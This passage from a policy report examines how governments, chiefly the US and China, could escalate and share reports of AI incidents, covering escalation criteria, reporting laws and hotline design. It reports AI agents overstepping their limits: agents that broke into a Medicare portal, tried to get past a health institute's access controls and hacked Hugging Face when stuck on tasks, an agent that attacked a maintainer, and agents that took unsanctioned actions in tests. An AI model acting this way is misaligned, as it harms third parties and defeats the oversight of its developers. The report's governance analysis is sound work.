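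The severity test needs to change before two rival governments could adopt it. As written in April, it escalates any severe harm, even harm confined to one country, so a fatal failure in a single American hospital could be escalated to officials in Beijing. The AI Act's separate rule on "widespread infringement" has a cross-border test that could be adapted. One version requires harm, or likely harm, to people in at least two member states other than the one where the act took place.

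### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through the criteria, along with variants in which they changed facts such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe, with a well-documented AI role |
| Grok users made sexualised deepfakes, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak | Escalate | A pattern of small harms across many countries |
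| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, held 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss, as researchers found it first |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Inferred spread across borders |
| An agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Limited harm, but a warning sign |
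| An alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI could have detected the danger but did not cause it |
| A Russian military intelligence influence campaign | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |
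| Russian disinformation planted for AI models to train on | Escalate | Spreading and hard to reverse |

The sequence worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI role. Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with the criteria. The military case was discarded, although Gomez and colleagues' second criterion excludes no domain and they estimate that the case would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. The ricin case was discarded because nobody knew whether AI had played a part, which under the first criterion is a reason to keep a case open. Gomez and colleagues also give two accounts of the deepfakes, one in which the combined harm crossed the severity threshold and another in which the case never got past level 3 in any category and escalated only because it crossed borders. They conclude that the severity scale barely works for manipulation and psychological harm,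 since it has no good measure for distress or lost dignity and doesn't rate harm to children any higher.

The sample included no theft of weights, so the test shows little about what may be the most important trigger. The sample also consisted of notable cases, several of them already famous, so it cannot show how many trivial incidents the criteria would escalate in an ordinary month.

Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, a channel between Washington and Beijing would probably have carried none of the five escalated cases. Governments or companies have linked three of them to states, including one to China, and Elmgren and Koh would handle attacks clearly attributed to states outside the channel. The other two are cumulative harms with no single starting point. Gomez and colleagues were asking when the world should coordinate, which is a much wider question than when one rival should contact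 another.

### The Medicare breach, step by step

Gomez and colleagues published their criteria two months before the Medicare breach, so the answers below are this report's own application of them. The answers are written from the viewpoint of an assessor in mid-August, when OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach.

An AI agent clearly caused the breach, and no exclusion applies. Nobody had stolen weights or asked for help with a weapon, so the only immediate condition left to assess is control. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any moment, but for 54 days it didn't know it needed to. On a strict reading, OpenAI's ability to stop the agent was not "confirmed" because nobody had checked it, so the case escalates at once. On a looser reading, control was no longer in question because the run was over by August. The looser reading seems closer to what Gomez and colleagues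 had in mind, so this section assumes it and continues the assessment.

Most of the remaining assessment depends on whether the incidents form a pattern. OpenAI's agents tried to get past the health institute's access controls a day or two after the Medicare breach and began their hack of Hugging Face 20 days after the breach. It isn't clear that the incidents shared a technical cause, but the agents behaved in much the same way, resorting to hacking when they got stuck on a task. The incidents fall within the 90-day window for similar behaviour, so they count as one cluster. The combined harms still look like level 2 or 3, because nobody was hurt and no medical records are known to have leaked. But the cluster escalates because it caused confirmed harm in both Australia and the United States.

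On its own, the breach gets much less attention. The harm was minor, confined to Australia and apparently no longer growing, so the assessor skips the cross-border test. The assessor therefore misses the best reason to tell the Australian government, that only Services Australia could close the hole in its own portal. Under these rules, assessors don't ask whether containment needs action abroad unless harm is still spreading. Little was irreversible, because the agency could replace its credentials and clean its server.

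The remaining test is for near misses, and its outcome depends on how close the agent came to Medicare's patient records. If the statistics site was properly isolated from those records, the incident is discarded. If luck kept the agent out, the incident is an alert, because other developers' agents have also broken into systems.

So the same breach can end in any of the three outcomes, depending on whether the assessor can connect it to the other incidents and how well the portal was separated from patient data. In August only OpenAI could make that connection. Taken alone, the failed attempt on the health institute would be discarded, since even a successful theft of health statistics would hardly have been severe. OpenAI's decision not to disclose it was therefore defensible by this standard, which is a fair argument against judging such attempts one at a time.

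### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 and found three design patterns that lead to under-detection. They added a fourth in a later version.

The most serious mistake is to wait for confirmed harm, because a developer can see that its weights have been stolen but can't see what the thief does with them. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, as Gomez and colleagues describe them, avoid this problem with a short list of diseases that governments must always report. Governments must tell the WHO about any case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new influenza subtype spreading among people, however mild it looks, so an official needs only a diagnosis to know that a case must be reported.

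Judging each incident alone can miss harm that builds up across many small ones. A million deepfakes can do serious harm even if each one does little, but SB 53's threshold refers to a "single incident". Under DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience for banks and other financial firms, a firm has to add together related incidents that share a root cause within six months. This works because each firm can see its own failures, but an AI developer can't see its competitors', so someone else, probably a government body, would have to add up AI incidents.

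Thresholds written in legal language are also slow to apply. An engineer would need a lawyer's help and several weeks to decide whether an incident breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". By contrast, staff can check DORA's thresholds against their own records, because they include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for legal terms before an incident and testing them in tabletop exercises.

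An ongoing problem makes a poor trigger if the agreement treats it as a single event. On OpenAI's figures, roughly 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that counts as an incident, the agreement is always triggered, and if it doesn't, nobody will notice when the problem gets worse. Fraud never stops either, so financial regulators act when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado call for similar baselines for AI, but none have been agreed yet. Elmgren and Koh exclude slow problems, which is sensible for an emergency line. Two governments could compare trends at their regular meetings instead.

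### Warning before harm, and the cost of false alarms

Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the effects. Stolen weights, help with mass-casualty weapons and loss of control all meet these conditions. They call this part of their sequence a "red line" gate. In AI policy, a red line is usually something that nobody may build or let a system do. As a trigger, it only obliges a party to call once the line has been crossed.

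The duty to call should cover any incident a party learns about, wherever the AI system comes from. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a scenario in which China learns that a third country's AI has begun gathering resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China and the United States might have minutes to act together, but Bessent's wording, "its models," would not oblige China to call because the AI is not Chinese.

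Elmgren and Koh include theft of weights by third parties but exclude attacks clearly attributed to a state, a distinction that is hard to apply because nobody knows on the first day who the thief is. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria for this reason, and because the WHO rules cover both natural and deliberate outbreaks. But the United States is unlikely to tell China about a theft it suspects China of committing. The exception for state attacks could be limited to those a government has already formally attributed, but officials who strongly suspected a state would probably still stay silent. A theft clause would also bind the two countries unequally, because several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

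Early triggers produce false alarms. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and erode trust in the process, while waiting can let avoidable harm spread. If one warning in twenty turns out to be real, sending all of them is worthwhile as long as the real one prevents more than nineteen times the harm a false one causes. That is probably true by a wide margin for stolen weights or a system out of control, but probably not for a vague report of odd chatbot behaviour. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because officials who have responded to several will be slower to answer the next call. A warning between rivals has a further drawback, since it reveals to the other side where a company's security failed.

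### A short list or a broad one

Officials can check a short list of triggering incidents quickly, both sides can see what they are agreeing to, and governments have less room to argue that they need not report an incident. Elmgren and Koh want a narrow scope, limited to technical information about risks the two countries share, partly because each side has to expect to benefit. The Commission similarly argues that limiting domestic reporting to serious incidents keeps authorities from being overwhelmed by reports that need no action.

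A short list of triggering incidents covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. It also leaves out near misses, although aviation has long had international standards on investigating them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI law that requires companies to report a near miss on its own. Yuyuan Tantian's argument for building up a record of cases also supports covering a wider range of incidents.

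The two can be combined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. In an agreement between the US and China, each side could have a duty to warn the other when it has reasonable grounds to believe that:

- someone without authorisation holds the weights of a listed frontier model, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained;
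- a model has given expert-level help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- an AI system acting outside its developer's intentions has broken into computers in the other party's territory, or its developer cannot shut it down.

The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" matters because a party that had to *know* could delay notification by investigating. The models should be on a list that both sides update, because a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Had the US and Australia had this clause, it would have covered the Medicare breach from the day the US government learned of it, without anyone having to grade the harm. The failed attempt on the health institute would have gone through the voluntary channel, along with other near misses and anything the drafters had not foreseen. Elmgren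 and Koh would make the arrangement voluntary. The list would then only show what each side expects to hear about, but a party that failed to report a listed incident would still find it harder to explain why.

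## Getting reports from companies to governments

A government can warn another country only about incidents it knows of, and private developers hold most of the evidence. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for about a month before it told Australia, and no federal rule required it to tell the US government. A duty to notify other governments therefore does little unless companies must also report incidents to their own government. As of December 2026, the EU and California require AI developers to report, New York's requirement starts in January, and the US has no federal requirement. China sets very short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, but those rules cover only some AI incidents.

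### The rules in force

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity | Administrative fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
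| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that have signed it | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
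| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal law | Nobody | – | – | – |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators, for incidents above a set severity | Cyberspace regulator, or the sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law |

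The main European rule for frontier models is Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones. It sets no fixed reporting deadline, but the Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, does. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show compliance in some other way, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares China's rules with those elsewhere. Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems, is already in force, although the EU has repeatedly delayed other parts of the Act.

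California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity. They can amend a report when they learn more, so wanting to give a full account, as OpenAI did in Australia, is no reason to wait. A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August.

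All US federal measures so far are voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. It does not require developers to report incidents. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of the board. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the auditors report to that committee, and the accord does not require anything to be sent to the government.

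Congress may require developers to report incidents through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties. The original text would also have stopped states from adding their own reporting rules, but on 19 November Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting stricter state laws survive (both versions are described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author. For now, the federal government's best source of mandatory reports is state laws that it has been trying to restrain. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, and in February the White House called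 a Utah bill with a 15-day reporting rule "unfixable".

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues describe the guidelines as advice to companies on preparing for and handling emergencies. The binding reporting deadlines are in the Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Those measures deal with damage to networks and data, so they would cover an AI agent that broke into a Chinese server, but probably not a chatbot that helped someone make a pathogen.

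China and the United States set very different deadlines for reporting incidents. In the power-grid case from the start of this report, the Chinese operator would have an hour to alert its regulator. If SB 53 applied at all, the American developer would have up to 15 days to tell California, unless lives were in imminent danger. It would have no deadline for telling the federal government. China could therefore ask for an explanation long before anyone in the federal government knew about the incident.

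### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most other countries have less than this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of places that host no frontier developer, from Brazil and India to the EU. It treats a reporting duty as having four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. If any part is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice.

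Their dataset, which runs to 30 July 2026, holds 105 records on serious incident reporting. Only 27 are provisions that impose or recommend a duty. The other 78 are cases where the researchers looked for a provision and confirmed that there was none. Eight jurisdictions have no duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the duties in EU law, so half the jurisdictions in the sample have no reporting duty of their own.

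Most of the 27 provisions are weak. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a definite deadline. Only three have both a consequence and a deadline, and one of those covers only the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no law in the sample requires a model's developer to report a serious incident. Schwab and colleagues left out the United States and China, so California's law does not contradict this. Korea has a binding AI act with a compute threshold, but its only provision for reporting incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial firms.

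Some governments use older reporting systems to collect reports of AI incidents. India's cyber emergency team, for example, includes AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report within six hours. This approach is quick and cheap because the regulator already knows the companies. But even a serious AI incident may not trigger a reporting requirement if it involves no data breach, outage or suspicious payment.

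A second study, using a different method, reached a similar result. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information up to the end of August to score 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

These gaps matter less for a deal between the US and China than for any wider agreement. Middle powers will more often be home to the victim than to the developer. A victim's government can learn of a break-in through ordinary cybersecurity reporting, but not whether the same model has done the same thing elsewhere. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different developers.

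### Incidents inside laboratories

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with released products in mind, but several of the worst incidents of 2026, including the Medicare breach, happened during training or testing. Schwab and colleagues report that in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people nineteen times across ten runs.

Article 73 applies to systems already on the European market. Article 55 applies to providers that have put a general-purpose model on that market, so an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory is probably outside it too. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face either. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both, now calls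 the veto a mistake. SB 53 does cover internal use in one way, by requiring large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their own assessments of the catastrophic risk it poses. But those summaries describe what a company thinks could go wrong, so a company can write one without mentioning an incident that has already happened.

OpenAI changed its position on this over the summer. Its June proposal for a federal law covered only incidents "involving deployed models" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), which would have excluded that month's Medicare breach. In August, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Monitoring is the right thing to ask for because the reporting deadlines in the table start only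 when a company discovers an incident, which it may never do if it doesn't read its logs.

It is reasonable to object to reporting rules that cover tests, because developers try to provoke bad behaviour in order to find it. A duty to report every result would overwhelm the regulator and might make companies test less. SB 53 already exempts deception that a test was designed to bring out. But the exemption doesn't need to extend to cases where an agent escapes the test. A rule could exempt everything that stays inside the developer's own systems and start the reporting period when an agent gets into a computer that belongs to someone else.

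Khan notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't see what people do with the model and has nothing to report. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, so an agreement that relied on developers' reports would require less of China than of the United States.

### Victims in another country

If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have told Cal OES. Cal OES could then have passed the report to the federal government, which could have told the Australian government, but neither would have been required to. Under the law, state officials "may" send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and foreign governments are not on the list. A company could therefore report on time under Californian law, and the flaw in the foreign portal could still remain open because the report never left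 California.

The victim's country can try to fill the gap, as Australia plans to with its 2027 legislation. Schwab and colleagues describe the general problem with this approach, which is that the country would be regulating companies it cannot license or tax. A threat of penalties should work on OpenAI, which wants Australian customers and offices. It would do little to a developer with no business in the country, and a small state has less to threaten with than Australia does. In those cases, only the developer's home government has real leverage, which is the strongest reason for an agreement to place a duty on that government.

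### Confidentiality, liability and whistleblowers

Companies will tell a regulator more if competitors, journalists and litigants can't read it. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub on this principle. The hub would be housed at NIST, the US standards agency, which doesn't punish anyone, just as NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. California's SB 53 also keeps incident reports confidential, by exempting them from the state's public records law. The public will see only anonymised summaries, the first of which is due from Cal OES on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

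Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this falls short of real public visibility. They have a point, since outsiders found several of the 2026 incidents by comparing public traces. Secrecy also creates a problem specific to international agreements. A company might describe a weakness to Cal OES in confidence, and an agreement could send part of that description to Beijing. Domestic law should specify beforehand which facts may go abroad. The victim needs to know which of its systems an agent reached, when, and whether the agent is still running, but usually not how the model works.

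The dispute over liability is harder. A company that reports a break-in by its agent gives evidence to anyone who might sue it. The June executive order adds to the worry because it tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI agents to get into computers illegally. The order targets criminals, and an accident is unlikely to qualify, but a cautious lawyer would still advise saying as little as possible. Two bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack. India's guidelines for its planned incident database separate reporting from punishment by promising that a report carries no threat of a penalty.

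Full immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could report the harm it caused and owe the victim nothing. Even OpenAI's proposal rejects "blanket safe harbors", though Khan observes that it never settles whether following the rules would protect a company or only count as evidence that it took care. The EU Code adopts the more modest principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protects the act of reporting without changing who is responsible for the harm. Combined with a serious fine for failing to report, it seems the best option, although $1 million is not a serious fine for a company with $500 million in revenue.

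Whistleblowers matter most for incidents inside laboratories, where employees may be the only witnesses. California's SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of an incident in the logs is not covered. The law also does not protect anyone for reporting to a foreign government, even one whose server the company's AI agent broke into.

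Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest things to pass for Congress, which can copy existing corporate fraud statutes. She adds that the protection depends on how the law defines what employees may report, and OpenAI's proposal leaves "severe risk" undefined. Disclosures under SB 53 go to officials, and the public records exemption covers them too, so an employer's objection that they leak trade secrets has less force than it would against disclosures to the press.

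### Whether notification should wait

Some researchers think that agreements between states are premature until domestic systems work. Chatham House argues, in a 2026 paper summarised by Schwab and colleagues, that meaningful global coordination is blocked while private firms hold the data on what models can do. It expects coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give a more technical reason in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They argue that triggers depend on definitions, and definitions depend on data that somebody collects, so if nobody collects the data, neither works. A notification duty without domestic reporting could also mislead, because Beijing might take months of silence from Washington as a sign that nothing had happened.

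Waiting for reporting laws would cause a long delay. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan found that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident in June 2026. Governments also learn about incidents through intelligence agencies, victims, outside researchers and their own testing. The UK institute discovered what its agents had done without a reporting law. A duty to pass on what a government already knows would cover incidents discovered in all these ways from the day it took effect.

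The case for starting now is stronger, provided that the United States couldn't comply simply by never asking its companies about incidents, as it could if the duty covered only what a government knows. The text should therefore also commit each side to create, by a fixed date, a domestic duty to report the listed incidents, including those that escape from internal tests, with a deadline in hours and a named national office to receive the reports. In the United States that would take an act of Congress. In the meantime, the administration could ask the six companies that signed the September accord to report voluntarily to a federal office. They have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so this would mainly require a phone number and a short list of incidents rather than a new institution.

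## Notifying another government

A government that learns of an incident has to reach someone abroad who can understand the warning and act on it within hours. The United States and China already have two emergency lines, but both have failed in several of the crises they were meant for.

### Calls that nobody answered

Both lines copy the one that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Before then, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegram. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that the ambassador used to pray that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to Western Union. Leaders used the link during the Six Day War, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and dozens of times in total, according to War on the Rocks. The link carried text, so each side had time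 to translate messages and kept a record of them. Operators tested it every hour.

The Chinese and American leaders have had a secure phone line since 1998, and their defence ministries added the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. Elmgren and Koh report that Beijing did not answer calls on the leaders' line after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. They also report that China left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even when both sides want to talk, a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice.

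The best-known hotline success came in 2020, when American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly called his Chinese counterpart to assure him there would be none. Ruhl cautions that governments keep most such calls secret, so nobody can say how often hotlines help.

The 2020 call reassured China about an American attack that it feared but that had not happened. After the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 aircraft collision near Hainan, Chinese citizens were dead, Washington was calling the events accidents, and Beijing did not yet want to talk. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network, the first call would be much more like those of 1999 and 2001. A channel for AI incidents therefore shouldn't depend on a senior official agreeing to talk. A duty officer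 can receive a written message, confirm that it arrived and pass it to engineers without taking a position on who is to blame.

### Three proposals

Weeks after the 2024 Geneva talks, Ruhl proposed an AI hotline for civilian and military systems, either a new line or an explicit agreement to use the existing ones. In Ruhl's military example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the Pentagon wants to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. Ruhl also suggested an agreement modelled on the US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which covered nuclear weapons accidents and warnings of planned missile launches. An AI version could include notice of major training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems.

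That last idea is weaker now than when Ruhl wrote about it. Ruhl could cite an executive order that required American companies to tell their own government about large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Asking for notice of training runs is also a much bigger request than asking for a warning about a break-in, because the notice would reveal to a competitor what a company is building.

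Elmgren and Koh's provisional 2026 recommendations are narrower. They call for a bilateral, civilian and voluntary channel that carries only technical facts about incidents and is not used to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. Both governments would formally recognise the channel, provide for its renewal and use it between emergencies. It would have three tiers of use, which draw on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

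Much of this design is meant to keep China from demanding concessions in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier mechanisms. A channel without enforceable commitments gives neither side much to bargain over, and it is safest when both governments fear similar things. Elmgren and Koh see signs of such shared fears in Xi's repeated warnings about loss of control and in the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model.

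Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would:

- develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- set the procedures for notification;
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. The two countries would introduce this structure in phases. The subgroups would cover civilian and military matters, and existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

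The last two proposals fit together well. Governments would use the dialogue to write the definitions and forms, and the channel to send warnings. The review function would give a government that has received a vague or late warning a regular occasion to ask why, which a hotline does not provide.

Brookings is sceptical that the next phase of talks can deliver a more ambitious idea from the analyst Paul Triolo, a crisis mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines on matters from model theft to military escalation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, wants reciprocal exchange on safety incidents but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. A form that both sides draft would meet that condition more easily than an American form translated into Chinese.

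### What Chernobyl changed

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force in October 1986. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

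The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to first tell the countries that an accident may affect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "forthwith" what happened, when and where. The state must then "promptly" send more detail, including the assumed or established cause, the likely course of events and any protective measures. It has to send only the data it has at the time, but must add to them as the emergency develops. It must also answer affected states' questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, and keep a contact point available around the clock.

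Several of these clauses would transfer to AI almost unchanged. The Convention covers the activities of companies "under its jurisdiction or control", so a government can't justify staying silent on the grounds that the reactor was private. The two-step duty also suits AI incidents, whose causes take time to trace. But the Convention requires notice "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours or days, and the notifying state judges for itself whether an accident could matter to another state. The list of covered activities includes any reactor but leaves out nuclear weapons, so governments may report weapons accidents but don't have to. An AI agreement will probably have a similar gap for military systems.

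The Convention has a mixed record. Ten days after the Fukushima accident began in 2011, the head of the IAEA said the emergency framework reflected the 1980s rather than the 21st century, Diplomatic Courier reported. A harder test came in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Germany's radiation protection office calculated that the release had probably happened in the southern Urals in the last week of September. Mayak, a large Russian nuclear plant in that region, denied being the source. When the IAEA asked, all its members sent data, but none declared an accident.

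Someone presumably knew, so the duty to notify failed, but the rest of the system still worked. Countries that detected the ruthenium told the IAEA in early October, and by 13 October it had shared the results with its members through its online exchange for incidents, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A channel for AI incidents also needs to carry reports from states that have only noticed signs of an incident, as victims and outsiders did in several of the 2026 cases.

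Governments revised the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to report SARS. The regulations require each country to keep a national contact point that the WHO can reach at any time, and to report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also ask a government about press reports and other unofficial information, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a statement from Wuhan's health authority about pneumonia cases. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

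### Keeping the line in use

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. They agreed on rules for manoeuvring near each other, on signals, and on reporting incidents through naval attachés. Officers from both navies also met every year to review the past year's incidents. These reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other military contacts stopped.

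The Chinese–American counterpart is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which Godek and Elmgren take as their model. It set up talks without rules of behaviour. The meetings were regular and the subject was narrow, two of the conditions they think keep a dialogue alive. Beijing suspended the talks in 2022 anyway, over Washington's high-level contacts with Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post. VOV World dates the last meeting before the break to December 2021, and the talks resumed in April 2024.

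The two cases probably differ because of who wanted the talks. American and Soviet ships sailed close to each other all over the world, so both navies risked losing one. Most of the dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China, which objects to the Americans being there at all. China therefore loses little by cancelling a meeting, and doing so shows its displeasure.

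For AI, the incentives are less clear. Most of the known incidents in 2026 involved American developers, so at first Beijing would probably receive more warnings than it sent. That gives China a reason to keep the channel open, but American officials might come to see it as one-sided. Still, Washington would need a working channel to persuade Beijing that an intrusion was an accident. Elmgren and Koh also prefer civilian hosts because military channels are more exposed to political shocks. This seems right, except in the case of tariff disputes.

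Since the United States and the Soviet Union opened their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1988, staff there have exchanged thousands of notices about missile launches, inspections and weapons movements. Nearly all of these notices are routine, but officers who handle them every week learn to recognize an unusual one and know whom to alert. Governments could get similar practice with an AI channel by using it to report near misses, newly found weaknesses in agents, and suspected incidents that turned out to be false alarms.

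### Who should staff it

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. State already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An equivalent centre for AI could have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI, which has testing agreements with the main American developers. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead.

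Neither government has chosen this arrangement so far. Bessent and He lead the dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that any choice of host will be awkward because both capitals have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can evaluate the models are not the ones with power. Bessent has authority from the president but only a small staff. CAISI can make recommendations but can't order a company to do anything. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days. The agency's annual budget is $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

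The Asia Society says the Geneva channel of 2024 ended mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. The change of administration could explain its end just as well. Still, a diplomat working alone at night could do little with a message about compromised credentials.

Bessent and He can remain the political leads, which gives the channel access to both countries' leaders, while a permanent watch office in each capital handles the messages. In Washington, that office could be the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose staff already work around the clock, with a CAISI engineer on call. It should copy urgent messages to the Pentagon so that officers don't have to guess what an intrusion means. In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration is the better choice because China's rules already require many incidents to be reported to it, though it would need a line to the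 police and the regulators that handle critical infrastructure.

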